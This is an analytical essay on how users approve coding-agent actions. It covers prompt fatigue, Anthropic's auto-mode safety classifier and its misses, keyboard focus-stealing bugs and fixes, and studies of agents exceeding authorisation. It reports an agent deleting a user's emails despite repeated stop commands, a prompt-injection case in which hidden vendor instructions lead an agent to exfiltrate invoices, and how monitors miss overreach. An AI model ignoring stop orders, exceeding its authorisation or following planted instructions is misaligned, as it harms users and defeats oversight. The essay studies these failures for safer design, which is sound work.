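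Players missed 11.7 per cent of the openly destructive commands, such as one that erases the whole disk, and 35 per cent of the commands that tried to access things outside the task, such as the user's cloud passwords. The hardest threat to catch was `npm run analyze`, which 64.7 per cent approved. This command runs whatever script the project has stored under the name "analyze", which in the game sent data to an outside server. The log just above the prompt showed the script's contents.

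Players missed the three threats of this type 52.5 per cent of the time, compared with 28.4 per cent for other attempts to send data out or run hostile code. The information was on the screen, but they had to read beyond the prompt to find it.

Suspicious players also blocked safe commands. Players refused a routine command that clears out old build files 45 per cent of the time, presumably because it starts with the same letters as the command that erases a disk. About 35 per cent of players caught every threat, but only 21 per cent did so while blocking at most one in five safe commands.

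The game is weaker evidence than Anthropic's study because its players chose to take part, knew they were looking for threats, and lost nothing real by missing one. It is better for comparing commands than for estimating how often people catch dangerous ones at work. However, it does suggest one reason why the results of the two experiments differ so much.

| Who answered the prompts | How common the bad actions were | Share stopped |
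|---|---|---|
| Yan's participants, asked about every action | 7 in 18 | 60% |
| Wauters's players | About 1 in 3 | About 67% |
| Anthropic's testers | One in a whole session | 14% |

People stopped a far larger share of bad actions when those actions were common, though the three tests also differ in many other ways. Excluding the call to the airport, which nearly everyone allowed, Yan's participants stopped about 68 per cent. Still, it makes sense that people look harder when they have just seen something suspicious, as they did in the coding experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. Everyday work has long runs of harmless prompts, so it most resembles the test in the bottom row.

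### Harm in real use

Experiments with planted commands can't show how much damage prompts prevent in practice. Anthropic therefore compared manual approval with auto mode in real sessions from May and June 2026. It used only sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. An AI model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10, and separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm graded 7 or above includes deleting rows from a live database. Harm this severe that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode.

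The comparison leaves out every session that the safety systems did not flag, which can distort it badly. For example, manual and auto mode could each have 10,000 sessions and 10 serious accidents. If the systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto mode sessions, including all those with accidents, the accident rates among flagged sessions would be 10/159 = 6.3 per cent and 10/417 = 2.4 per cent. These match Anthropic's results, even though the two modes would be equally safe. The counts here are invented, but nobody can rule them out from the published percentages without the flagging rates.

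Users also chose their own mode at the time. Developers working on live systems may have kept manual approval because their work was risky, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. Auto mode lets an agent run longer, which gives each session more chances to go wrong and biases the comparison in the other direction. The result is consistent with the tester study but adds only modest support for it.

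Reports of actual damage show more clearly how prompts fail. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of 13 coding agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most came from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report faults. Of the 290 reports, 158 described harm that had happened, 49 demonstrated an attack, and 83 described a weakness without showing that it had caused harm.

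The researchers found that user review contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80, the user had approved actions automatically, often by switching on what developers call "YOLO mode", which stops an agent from asking. In 31, the prompt didn't give the user enough information. The two counts add up to 111, so at least six reports involved both problems.

A prompt can be accurate without telling the user what an action will do. A prompt to run `python3 setup.py` names the command correctly, but the script could do anything, and the user would have to open the file to find out. Reducing habituation would help little in these cases, because even a very attentive user can't judge an effect that the prompt doesn't show.

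The 80 automatic approvals are harder to interpret. They seem to support prompts because they show what can happen when nobody checks an action, but Zhong and colleagues attribute users' choice to approve automatically partly to the prompts themselves, which can number in the hundreds per session. The collection also can't show how often prompts work, because hardly anyone files a report after reading a prompt and pressing Deny.

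Zhong and colleagues propose having the user decide after the effects are known. Their system, YoloFS, lets an agent work on a staged version of the files and leaves the originals alone until the user has seen a list of what the agent changed, deleted or renamed. It asks in advance only about sensitive access, such as reading a password, which nobody can undo. In eight of 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage. In the other three, the changes were still waiting for the user's review. With the shared folder, the list would show the template's name under "deleted" while the file was still safe, but the user would still have to read it.

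### Giving the decision to a second AI system

When Anthropic introduced auto mode as a trial, its *Auto mode for Claude Code* described asking before every file change and command as "a safe default". On 14 August 2026, the company instead made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans, unless the user or an administrator had already set something else. On 22 October, it announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow the next week on the same plans. Users can switch back, and the company still advises them to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

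Auto mode lets the agent read and search files without a check. It also lets the agent edit files inside the project, since the user can usually reverse those edits. A separate AI model checks shell commands, web requests and changes elsewhere on the machine. That model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't argue it into a bad decision. It first makes a quick judgement that errs towards blocking, then reasons at more length about any action it flagged.

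In tests of the original version on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the quick judgement alone blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, and the full process blocked 0.4 per cent. When the check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer alternative or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

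One of Anthropic's own examples shows the check at its best. A user asked an agent to set up read-only access to billing records, and the agent tried to assign a role with full control of the account. The check detected that the role went far beyond the request. A busy person could easily have approved the command because it did provide access to billing.

The original version of the check missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had written as consent. For example, a user might have written "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed set of code changes, and the model took this as permission to overwrite the project's shared history. Anthropic calls such messages "approval-shaped evidence".

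Vague requests make this much worse. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an early version of the check on tasks where the user's aim was clear but the request left open how much the agent could touch. It missed about four in five of the actions that went too far. The check never examined edits inside the project, which made up over a third of all actions, but it also missed most of the unsafe actions it did examine. Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's figures, since they chose their tasks to be difficult, and Anthropic has since strengthened the check. But people often give agents requests this vague, such as "clear out the old files."

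In Anthropic's tests against prompt injection, Trajectory Labs, an outside firm, made 720 attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. But attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time on average even with permission checks switched off, so the tests show little about how much protection auto mode adds. The comparison for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, is more informative about checks in general, because attacks succeeded 19 per cent of the time with full access and 5.8 per cent with OpenAI's automatic review. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), writing on his blog the day after Anthropic's announcement, agreed that an automated check is better than constant prompting, but wanted independent confirmation of the injection results. He preferred to limit what an agent can reach.

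### Stopping danger and making a decision

The case for replacing prompts is strong if their purpose is to stop dangerous commands. The check caught more than six times as many as the testers did, and fatigue doesn't affect it. Anthropic also reports that 62 per cent of users had already, at some point, turned off permission checks or told Claude Code not to ask again about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. Auto mode gives these users a safeguard they didn't have before.

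Anthropic concedes that the change to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reads every prompt. The tester study suggests that such people are rare, but that doesn't justify taking away a safeguard that works for them, and auto mode lets them switch back.

A deeper objection is that people refuse commands for reasons other than danger. In the earlier calculation, at least 29 of every 30 refusals were of harmless commands. Some were probably mistakes, like those of the players who wouldn't let the agent clear out its build files. In other cases, the user may have wanted a different method or known something the agent didn't. A check designed to block destructive or irreversible actions isn't meant to stop actions that are merely unwanted. If the user writes "delete everything in the shared folder from before 2024", the check may correctly classify the deletion as requested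 and allow it, even if the folder contains an old template the user wanted to keep.

By the five-part test, nobody decided to delete the template in that case, because the user never saw its name. At most, the user decided to let the check handle such actions. That could be a real decision, like a rule set in advance, if the user knows roughly what the check looks for and lets through. Calling it a decision is much less convincing when the user never picked the mode. People who had not set a default before August received a notice, and their next session started in auto mode.

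Defenders of the check can reply that a prompt most people approve unread doesn't produce decisions either, and that users can stay involved by watching. Some evidence supports this. New users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20 per cent of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, and Wu and colleagues cite usage records in which experienced users do so more often but also interrupt the agent more. These experienced users seem to be watching the agent instead of approving each action. Watching works for mistakes that unfold slowly enough to interrupt, but a deletion usually happens too fast.

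The failure of prompts does little to support the case for on-screen guidance. A guided user who makes forty clicks sees forty marks, nearly all of them harmless, and habituation develops under those conditions. Anthropic's testers also had to press something before each command could run, but that didn't make them read. Seeing the files should help in the cases Zhong and colleagues describe, where the user had nothing useful to read, but a prompt that listed the thirty-eight file names would help about as much.

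## Prompts that take the keyboard while the user is typing

If a confirmation prompt appears while the user is typing, a letter meant for the middle of a sentence can answer it before the user notices the prompt. A user who approves a command without reading it has usually at least pressed a key in response to the prompt.

What the user types goes to the one window or control that has keyboard focus. Users move the focus by clicking or pressing Tab. Programs can move it too, which helps when someone opens a search box and wants to type in it straight away. Focus stealing happens when a window or prompt takes the focus without the user having chosen it. The user keeps typing, but the keystrokes go to the new window or prompt, where they may have a different effect.

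Most dialogs follow something the user has just done. A person who presses Save, for example, half expects a question about overwriting the old file. But a coding agent's prompt can appear at any moment, whenever the agent reaches a command that needs permission, and users often spend the wait typing their next instruction in the same window. Enter sends that instruction, but in some agents it also approves the command, and a single letter or digit may approve it too.

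Accidental approvals are much more likely when a prompt accepts single-letter answers. Suppose a user takes 30 seconds to type a message, presses Enter to send it, and needs half a second to notice a prompt and stop typing. If only Enter approves, the user risks approving the prompt by accident only when it opens in the last half-second, a sixtieth of the time. If letters also approve, the risk lasts the whole time the user is typing.

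### Approvals that nobody meant to give

In *1.5.5 Popup grabbing &lt;enter&gt; key again wiping out code*, a post on the public forum for the code editor Cursor, a user reports losing a file in a version from August 2025. The user was about to send a message when Cursor's built-in AI agent asked to check out some files, which can overwrite unsaved work with an earlier version. The user pressed Enter, which approved the request, and had to recreate the lost file. According to the user, Cursor had already fixed this fault once.

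A prompt can also catch a keystroke from someone who isn't writing to the agent. A commenter in *Composer hijacks focus* was twice doing other work in a terminal when the agent's prompt took the focus just as they pressed Enter. In *ENTER for search interface conflicts with ENTER for agent approval dialog*, a user who pressed Enter while searching the chat approved an agent's request instead.

*CMD+Enter confirms deletion instead of sending new message to the agent* describes another case. Cursor's agent asked to delete some files, but the user disagreed and typed a new task. The deletion prompt was off the screen but still active, so pressing Cmd+Enter to send the message confirmed the deletion instead. Nothing seemed to happen at first, so the user pressed it a few more times, and the agent deleted the files. Cursor's reply confirmed the bug and warned that it could trigger "a destructive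 action without clear consent". The user later restored the files.

In *Queing the next messages cancels dialog to run the command*, Eugen reported that pressing the same shortcut, Cmd+Enter, to send a message cancelled a command that Eugen wanted to run. This is usually less harmful than running a command by accident, because a user can ask for a command again but may not be able to undo one.

These reports show that the fault exists, but not how common it is. At least two of them, about the search box and the cancelled command, came from the same person. One user, in *Inadvertent typing due to cursor bug* (2025), said it happened two or three times an hour, but Cursor could not reproduce the problem. Makers could better estimate how often it happens by recording how quickly users answer each prompt. An approval within a fifth of a second is either an accident or a reflex, because nobody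 can read and judge a command that fast.

Makers of assistants other than Cursor were also fixing this problem in late 2026. Releasebot's *AI Coding Assistants Release Notes* (2026) collects makers' own descriptions of their updates. On 30 November 2026, xAI changed its agent, Grok Build, so that a number inside typed text no longer answers a permission prompt. The next day, Factory fixed its agent, Droid, so that a key pressed before an approval prompt appears no longer answers it.

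According to release notes reprinted by Matins (2026), Claude Code had been treating messages from scheduled tasks and webhooks (automatic notifications from other services) as keyboard input. Such a message could approve a pending action with nobody at the keyboard. Anthropic fixed this in June 2026.

### Lost text and hidden explanations

A prompt can also do damage without the user approving anything. In some versions of Cursor from late August and early September 2025, keyboard focus jumped to the open code file whenever the agent asked to run a command. Users reported in *Enter key short cut not working on macOS to run terminal command* that the rest of the message they were writing had gone into their code. Cursor announced a fix in version 1.6.3.

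Users of Google Antigravity, another code editor with built-in agents, have reported losing text they were typing. *UI Bug* reports that an approval request wiped whatever the user was typing in the chat box. *Prompt text clears when a permission dialog appears*, by ElAmir_Mansour, describes the same fault, although the person who replied on Google's forum could not reproduce it. The loss matters more when the message was a correction. For example, a user halfway through typing "skip the budget template" might be interrupted by a request to delete files, and would have to remember to refuse it before retyping the correction.

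Prompts can even make it harder to stop an agent. Crush is an open-source coding agent that runs in a terminal. In an earlier version, users had to close an open dialog before they could quit with Ctrl+C, according to Charm's *ctrl+c is back!*.

In other reports, the user can still type, but part of the interface covers the agent's explanation or a button the user needs. A user in *UI regressions in Antigravity* complained that a card listing the agent's changes covered the end of its reply, so they had to deal with the card before they could finish reading. Another user in the same thread could not click Accept because the text box covered the button.

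In a terminal, the explanation for a command can scroll out of view. SynapseAI's *Auto-scroll hides context when permission dialog appears* summarises a bug report in which Claude Code's output kept moving, and the reason for a command had left the screen by the time the user saw the prompt. This account is second-hand, but makers have fixed similar faults. Factory's *Full Changelog* (2026) records an August change that keeps the agent's context visible while the user answers its question. Anthropic's notes in Releasebot include a fix for lines that went missing above tall permission prompts.

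These faults need different repairs. Ignoring stray keys helps a user who approves an action by pressing the wrong key, but not one who may mean to approve it and can't see the explanation needed to judge it.

### How Crush ignores stray keys

Crush's permission prompt accepts three letters: a for allow, s for allow for the session, and d for deny. Enter confirms whichever option is selected, and Esc denies.

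Suppose Crush asks to delete the old files in the shared folder while the user is typing an objection, "skip the budget template". The prompt accepts the letters a, s and d as answers. If it opens just before the user types the s in "skip", that letter grants permission for the rest of the session. If it opens one letter later, the first answer it receives is the d in "budget", which refuses the request.

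Klukas, in *fix(permissions): ignore all keys briefly after dialog opens*, fixed this with two timers that start when the prompt opens. The first runs for 200 milliseconds and restarts with every key press. The second runs for 1.5 seconds and never restarts. Crush discards every key press until either timer runs out, and then a key can answer the prompt. Holding down a key produces repeated key presses, which could keep the prompt from ever accepting an answer if there were no second timer.

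Charm's *Friday patch*, the release notes for the repair, gives a single limit of 350 milliseconds, but the code Klukas contributed uses the two timers. The discarded letters do not return to the user's message, so part of a word may be missing, but that is a minor problem compared with granting a permission the user did not intend.

How well this works depends on how fast the user types. *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018) reports on 168,960 volunteers who copied 15 sentences. The average gap between key presses was 239 milliseconds, longer than Crush's first timer. The fastest tenth of typists averaged 122 milliseconds and the slowest tenth 481.

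If someone types one key exactly every *g* milliseconds, the number of keys Crush discards depends on whether *g* is above or below 200. If *g* is below 200, each key restarts the first timer before it runs out, so Crush discards every key until the 1.5-second limit. If *g* is above 200, Crush discards at most one key. The prompt opens at a random point between two key presses, so the chance that the next key arrives after the timer runs out, and is accepted, is (*g* − 200)/*g*. If that key arrives sooner, Crush discards it and restarts the timer, which runs out before the following key arrives.

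| Typist | Average gap | Chance that the first key gets through | If the user keeps typing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest tenth | 122 ms | None | Crush discards about a dozen keys |
| Average | 239 ms | 16% | The second key gets through at the latest |
| Slowest tenth | 481 ms | 58% | The second key gets through at the latest |

A key that reaches the prompt answers it only if it is a, s or d. Those letters make up a little under a fifth of ordinary English text, so a user who types ten more letters without noticing the prompt has an almost nine in ten chance of answering it. Most of those answers would be approvals, because a and s both approve and each is more common than d.

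Because people type unevenly, a keystroke is less likely to get through in the middle of a word and more likely to at the start. Dhakal and colleagues found average gaps of about 176 to 215 milliseconds for common pairs of letters. The overall average is higher partly because people pause before the first letter of a word. In "skip the budget template", that first letter would grant permission for the session.

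The typing study probably makes Crush's repair look better than it is in practice. Its volunteers memorised each sentence before typing it as quickly as they could, whereas someone instructing an agent also has to work out what to write, and so probably pauses more often. Any pause longer than 200 milliseconds lets the next key through.

A longer first timer would help and have little downside, since nobody needs to approve a command within half a second of seeing it. But timing alone doesn't show whether a user has stopped to read the prompt or to think of a word. The 1.5-second limit has a similar weakness, because Crush starts accepting keys after that long even if the user has been typing continuously and has probably not noticed the prompt.

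### Other ways to tell an answer from typing

Web browsers had a version of this problem long before coding agents did. A malicious page could ask the user to type something or double-click, then open a security dialog just in time for the next key press or click to land on it. Firefox therefore disables the button on some security prompts for a short time after they appear. The delay works well against a single stray press, but less well when the user is in the middle of typing a paragraph.

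Windows limits which programs can bring a window to the front while the user is working in another program. A program that isn't allowed to do so can flash its taskbar button instead. When someone is writing an email, the limit protects them from an agent running in another window, but it doesn't protect someone who is typing to the agent, because the prompt opens in the program they are already using.

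When a program needs administrator approval, Windows by default dims the desktop and shows the request on a separate screen that ordinary programs cannot control, mainly to stop software from approving its own requests. That protection matters more when agents can operate the mouse and keyboard. The Claude Code fault with scheduled tasks shows what can happen when software cannot tell a person's key press from an automatic message. A separate screen also makes the prompt hard to overlook, but it interrupts everything else, which would be too disruptive for an agent that asks a hundred times a day.

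Requiring a mouse click would prevent nearly all accidental approvals from typing. One of Cursor's windows had a prompt that required a click, apparently by mistake. Ofer_Morag_Brin, in *Enter key does not approve shell commands in Agents Window (Glass UI)*, reported this as a bug, and Cursor promised to restore the Enter key in version 3.8. Several users in the earlier Cursor thread also wanted Enter to approve commands, but others there complained that they had run commands by accident because it did.

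The objection to clicking is serious. In *permission popup need to have focus immediately to use without keyboard*, a 1Password user wrote that the password manager's permission window appeared without keyboard focus, so they had to reach for the mouse each time. This is tiring for people who work in a terminal all day, and people who can't use a mouse may be unable to answer at all.

A better compromise is to leave the keyboard focus where it is and provide a shortcut that moves it to the prompt. The user would press the shortcut, read the request and press Enter. One Cursor user described having to do almost exactly this with Cmd+Y and found it annoying. The shortcut adds a key press each time, but a stray Enter can't approve anything unless the user has first chosen to answer.

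A prompt can also require the user to hold a key down. ClaudeNotch, an app that shows Claude Code's prompts at the top of a Mac's screen, accepts a single key for most answers. According to ClaudeNotch, the user must press and hold for risky commands. Typing data suggest that a hold is a good signal. The gaps between keys vary fourfold between the fastest and slowest typists, but Dhakal and colleagues found that both groups hold each key down for about the same time, 104 and 129 milliseconds on average. A half-second hold would therefore stand out from almost anyone's typing. It is harder to build into a terminal, because many terminals report when a key goes down but not when it comes up.

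In *Agent pop-up conflicts with chat window input UX agonizing pain*, a forum user suggested the simpler rule that if the user is writing a message, the agent should wait until they send it before asking. Waiting also helps because the message may change what the agent was about to do. For example, an instruction to skip the template would reach the agent before it asked to delete the files. But the agent would need to show that it was waiting, or an abandoned draft could hold it up for hours.

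Keeping approval requests inside the terminal saves the user from changing windows, but it doesn't solve the problem by itself, because the same keyboard still serves both the conversation and the approval. OpenOxide's *Approval Flow* compares Aider, a coding agent that asks its questions as lines of terminal text, with OpenAI's Codex, which draws a box over the terminal and accepts shortcut keys. Aider's questions default to "y", so pressing Enter on an empty line can approve an action.

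Codex has also been moving towards questions that users can answer later. *Asynchronous TUI Questions in Codex CLI v0.154* (Vaughan, 2026) describes test versions in which the agent shows such questions in the terminal. They are about what the user wants, such as a choice the agent could not foresee. Permission prompts could work the same way if the agent has other work to do in the meantime.

Some proposed fixes prevent accidental approvals by approving nearly everything automatically, which also takes the decision away from the user. SynapseAI's *VS Code* summarises a report that pressing Enter, Space, 1 or 2 while typing a message could approve a Claude Code prompt. It suggests a script that automatically allows file edits and every shell command except those matching two dangerous patterns.

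### Guidance that leaves the keyboard alone

On-screen guidance avoids most of these problems. Clicky's triangle, for instance, requires no approval, and stray keystrokes go to the program the user was already working in. Clicky and AskEase, the assistant for blind users, also help only when asked, so neither interrupts the user mid-sentence.

This advantage of guidance over confirmation prompts doesn't depend on how carefully people read. It is limited, though, because the guided program may have its own dialogs. If the user follows a mark to Delete and the file manager asks for confirmation, pressing Enter may well confirm the deletion. But that dialog appears in direct response to the user's click, so the user is much less likely to be typing when it opens.

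An overlay can still cover something important, like the card in Antigravity that hid the end of the agent's reply. A panel explaining the step could hide the list of files, while a triangle beside a button hides very little. If the overlay lets clicks pass through, the user could click on something hidden beneath it.

People can also miss an overlay that doesn't take the focus. If the overlay offers guidance, missing it only delays a task the user was doing anyway. But an agent waiting for permission may sit idle while its user works elsewhere and assumes it is making progress. Makers have responded by making prompts harder to miss. In May 2026, Factory added optional sounds for when a session needs the user, and changed its terminal tool to return to the session whenever a prompt appears. Sounds are safer because they attract attention without changing what the user is looking at.

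For a consequential action such as deleting files, it is usually better for the user to miss a prompt than to answer it by accident, since the files are still there when they come back. The deletion prompt in Cursor was off-screen, where the user could not see it, but it still accepted their keystrokes. If the prompt had ignored the keyboard while it was out of view, those files would not have been deleted.

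## Which actions need the user, and when to ask

An agent that asked only before consequential actions would cause fewer accidental approvals and give users less reason to stop reading its prompts. But it would have to recognise those actions, and current agents often misjudge what they may do without asking.

### When agents overstep

Yan recounts the case of Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. In February 2026, Yue asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which of her emails to archive or delete, and told it, "don't action until I tell you to." It started deleting anyway. Willison (2026) reproduces messages in which it prepares to delete everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its own list of emails to keep. Over three minutes, Yue asked from her phone what it was doing, told it not to do that, told it to stop and finally typed "STOP OPENCLAW".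 It carried on, and she had to run to the computer. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, reports that she lost hundreds of emails.

The same approach had worked on a small test inbox. Yue's real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which an agent condenses the earlier part of its conversation to make room for more, and the agent lost the instruction to wait. According to 404 Media's *Meta Director of AI Safety Allows AI Agent to Accidentally Delete Her Inbox*, she called it a "rookie mistake", but if a specialist can make it, many other users will too. A limit built into the software that carries out the agent's actions would have stayed in force, because it doesn't depend on text that compaction can remove.

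In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents do things the user never authorised. They expanded 44 documented cases into 286 tasks. For each task they wrote down the user's instruction, what would count as finishing, and which actions would exceed what the user had authorised. In one task, the agent may consult a forum about a programming error but may not post there through the user's account.

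Four AI models attempted every task at two levels of reasoning effort in each of three agent programs, for 6,864 runs in total. The test software didn't block the forbidden actions, so avoiding them was up to the agent. Agents overstepped in 19.2 per cent of runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 to 26.6 per cent depending on the model, effort and program, but more reasoning made almost no difference overall.

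This one-in-five rate doesn't measure how often everyday requests go wrong, because Zhang and colleagues built the tasks from known failures and added pressures that might lead an agent astray. *SNARE* (2026) reports a very similar rate, 19.51 per cent, for harmless coding requests, but again in scenarios designed to bring out the behaviour. The rate also depends on what the user writes. When Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, spelled out in the prompt what Claude Code was allowed to do, it never overstepped. When they removed that statement from the same scenarios, it overstepped in 17.1 per cent of them. Few users write out such limits, and Yue's experience shows that a written limit can get lost.

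Agents can overstep without causing direct harm. Zhang and colleagues compared 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the forbidden action would directly harm someone's safety or privacy. Agents overstepped in 17.9 per cent of runs where it would and 20.8 per cent of runs where it would not, a gap that could be due to chance. In matched pairs, agents also overstepped more often under ordinary pressures in the task (23.5 per cent) than under malicious instructions planted by an attacker (17.6 per cent), so a defence aimed only at attackers would miss much of the problem.

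Agents that consulted the user before finishing the task overstepped in 14.0 per cent of runs, compared with 21.6 per cent for agents that did not. Some of that difference may arise because cautious agents both ask more and overstep less. The user in these tests was an AI model instructed to refuse anything outside the original request. Real people are more lenient. When Yan's participants had to approve every action, they still allowed 40 per cent of the actions that went beyond the task.

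### What makes an action consequential

The definition of a consequential action used so far is too broad to help an agent decide when to ask, because it includes anything that affects data, which is almost everything an agent does. A more useful definition is based on whether anyone can undo the effects, how bad they could be, who would bear them, and whether the user asked for the action.

An agent needs to ask the user when the stakes are high and the request doesn't clearly cover this particular action on this particular target. The stakes depend on how large the harm could be, whether it can be undone and who would bear it. A user who types "tell Ana I'll be ten minutes late" has already decided to send that message, so a prompt before sending adds little. If the request is "clear out the old files", the agent should ask before deleting the budget template, because the user hasn't decided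 to delete it and a colleague would bear the loss.

If nobody asked for a low-stakes action, the agent should usually just leave it undone. Zhang and colleagues imagine a user who asks for suggestions about her inbox and finds that the agent has already deleted some promotional emails. She has lost nothing she wanted, but they argue that the agent has still damaged her trust and her control over it. Her loss of trust would be reasonable, because an agent that makes harmless deletions without being asked gives her no reason to think it would stop at a harmful one.

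People seem to agree roughly on which actions need the user. In *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2026), 20 employees of a large technology company gave instructions to what they believed was an agent on a holiday rental or shopping website, but a researcher in another room was moving the mouse. The tasks included a purchase, a message to another person, and cases where the "agent" got stuck or chose the wrong option.

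Participants consistently wanted the agent to ask before doing anything irreversible. One thought people would soon let an agent pay for a pizza but would hesitate over larger sums. Participants wanted the agent to hand control back when it was about to contact somebody, even if they were not watching. One wanted to go step by step through registering a bus card, only because they had never done it before. Familiarity affects whether a user can judge the stakes, although it isn't part of the definition.

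People stated these preferences in interviews and may behave differently when they are busy. Their preferences may also give less weight to harm to others than a good rule should. A user who switches off tiresome prompts saves time, but the harm falls on the colleague who needed the template.

### An email, a sharing setting and an invoice file

Three actions test the definition.

| Action | Can anyone undo it? | Possible harm | Who bears it | Did the user ask for it? |
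|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sending an email | Rarely, once it has arrived | None to severe, depending on the contents and recipient | The sender, the recipient and anyone the email mentions | Often, though perhaps not in these words |
| Opening a file to anyone with the link | The setting, yes; what people have already read, no | Grows while the link is open | Anyone whose information is in the file | Perhaps only for one person to see it |
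| Sending an auditor a file the agent put together | No | Depends on what went into the file | The company and its suppliers | Yes for totals, no for the underlying data |

How consequential an email is depends on its contents and recipient, so an agent or a check has to take both into account. A rule that sorts actions by type can't distinguish a note saying the user is late from a salary list sent to the wrong address, so it must either require confirmation for both or allow both. Yan's categories had this problem, because spending money, sending information and deleting things each covered some actions the task needed and some that went beyond it.

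The sharing setting shows why it isn't enough to consider whether the user can undo a change. Turning off a public link takes seconds, but people who have already copied the file still have it. The action is also easy to miss, because a sharing menu doesn't obviously belong with the sending, buying and deleting that Osaurus treats as consequential. An agent might open the link to everyone because that is the quickest way to let Ana see the file, even though the user didn't ask for it to be public.

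The hardest of the three is a step that looks harmless but completes a harmful sequence. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send only the totals to an outside auditor. A note from a vendor contains hidden instructions, which the agent follows by copying the individual invoices into report.csv. It then asks permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient, the agent is allowed to send files, and the file name looks ordinary. Only the file's history shows that sending it would break the user's rule.

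The consequences of an action can therefore depend on steps the agent took much earlier. The paper introduces a monitor that records what the agent does and ignores the agent's account of it. When the agent writes a file, the monitor links it to every source the agent drew on, and these links carry over to any later copy. In a test with 80 forbidden actions detectable only from the agent's history, the monitor caught 69. It caught 48 without the links between files and 16 without any accumulated history.

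Blocking whatever the monitor flagged or could not assess also worked well. With one small AI model, this cut harmful effects from 52 to 6 in 120 runs containing an attack, while legitimate tasks completed fell only from 104 to 100 out of 120. However, the monitor had a nearly complete record of the agent's actions, which ordinary desktop programs may not supply. When the researchers withheld part of that record, the monitor caught 51 of the 80, and blocking every uncertain case held up more legitimate work.

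### When to stop and check

An agent that works for half an hour on a misunderstanding wastes the user's time, even when every step is reversible. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) treat the timing of checks as a problem of saving time. They first watched eight people use three commercial and open-source agents for tasks such as planning a trip and editing an image. Seven of them disliked having to wait until the end to check the result.

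When something had gone wrong, people mostly followed the same cycle:

1. **Confirmation:** they compared the result with what they wanted.
2. **Diagnosis:** they went through the steps from the beginning to find the first mistake.
3. **Correction:** they told the agent how to fix it.
4. **Redoing:** they waited while the agent repeated that step and everything after it.

Checking often means more confirmation, while checking rarely means longer diagnosis and more redoing. The formula from Zhou and colleagues adds up the expected time. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i* and will next check after step *j*. If each kind of work takes the same time at every step, the expected time from step *i* to the end of the task is:

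*T*(*i*, *j*) = *c* + *P* × *V*(*j*) + the sum, over every step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*, of *q*(*m*) × [(*m* − *i*) × *d* + *f* + (*j* − *m* + 1) × *r* + *V*(*m* − 1)]

The symbols mean:

- *c*: the time to confirm the result at step *j*
- *P*: the probability that every step from *i* + 1 to *j* is right
- *V*(*j*): the expected time from step *j* to the end if the later checks come at the best points
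- *q*(*m*): the probability that step *m* is the first wrong one
- *d*: the time to inspect one step during diagnosis
- *f*: the time to tell the agent how to fix the mistake
- *r*: the time the agent needs to redo one step

The part before the sum covers the confirmation and, if the agent has made no mistakes, the rest of the task. The sum covers each step where the first mistake could have happened. The formula leaves out the agent's first attempt because it takes the same time no matter when the user checks. A computer works backwards from the last step to find the set of checks with the lowest total time.

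Suppose that a task has two steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of being right, and that confirming takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 5, explaining the fix takes 15 and redoing a step takes 60.

If the user checks after each step, a wrong step adds 5 + 15 + 60 = 80 seconds and then needs another check. The expected time *V* for one step is 10 + 0.2 × (80 + *V*), which gives *V* = 32.5 seconds, or 65 seconds for two steps.

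If the user checks only at the end, the result can be wrong in two ways. The first step is wrong 20 per cent of the time, which adds 5 + 15 + 120 = 140 seconds because the agent must redo both steps, and the user must then check the whole task again. The first step is right and the second wrong 16 per cent of the time, which adds 10 + 15 + 60 = 85 seconds, plus an expected 32.5 seconds to get the remaining step right. The expected time is therefore *T* = 10 + 0.2 × (140 + *T*) + 0.16 × (85 + 32.5), which gives *T* = 71 seconds.

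Checking after each step is therefore slightly faster. With an agent that gets 95 per cent of steps right, the same calculation gives a total of about 29 seconds with a check after each step and 23 with a single check at the end. Zhou and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulated 16-step task. When the agent was right 70 per cent of the time or less, the best schedule had a check after nearly every step, and at 99 per cent it had a single check at the end.

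They then tested the schedule on 48 people, using a simulated agent so that they could control its mistakes. Each person supervised the agent while it filled a shopping cart, edited images and played a cooking game, and checked its work sometimes at the scheduled points and sometimes only at the end. The scheduled checks cut the average time by 13.54 per cent, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 of the 48 people (81 per cent) preferred them.

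The time saved depended on when the agent made its mistake. Scheduled checks saved about 29 per cent when the mistake came early and 2 per cent when it came in the middle, but added 4.5 per cent when it came late. The comparison also used only runs in which the agent made a mistake. At the accuracies the researchers assumed, about a third of runs would have had no mistake, and extra checks can only lengthen those runs. The average saving in practice would therefore be smaller, and it would shrink further as agents improve.

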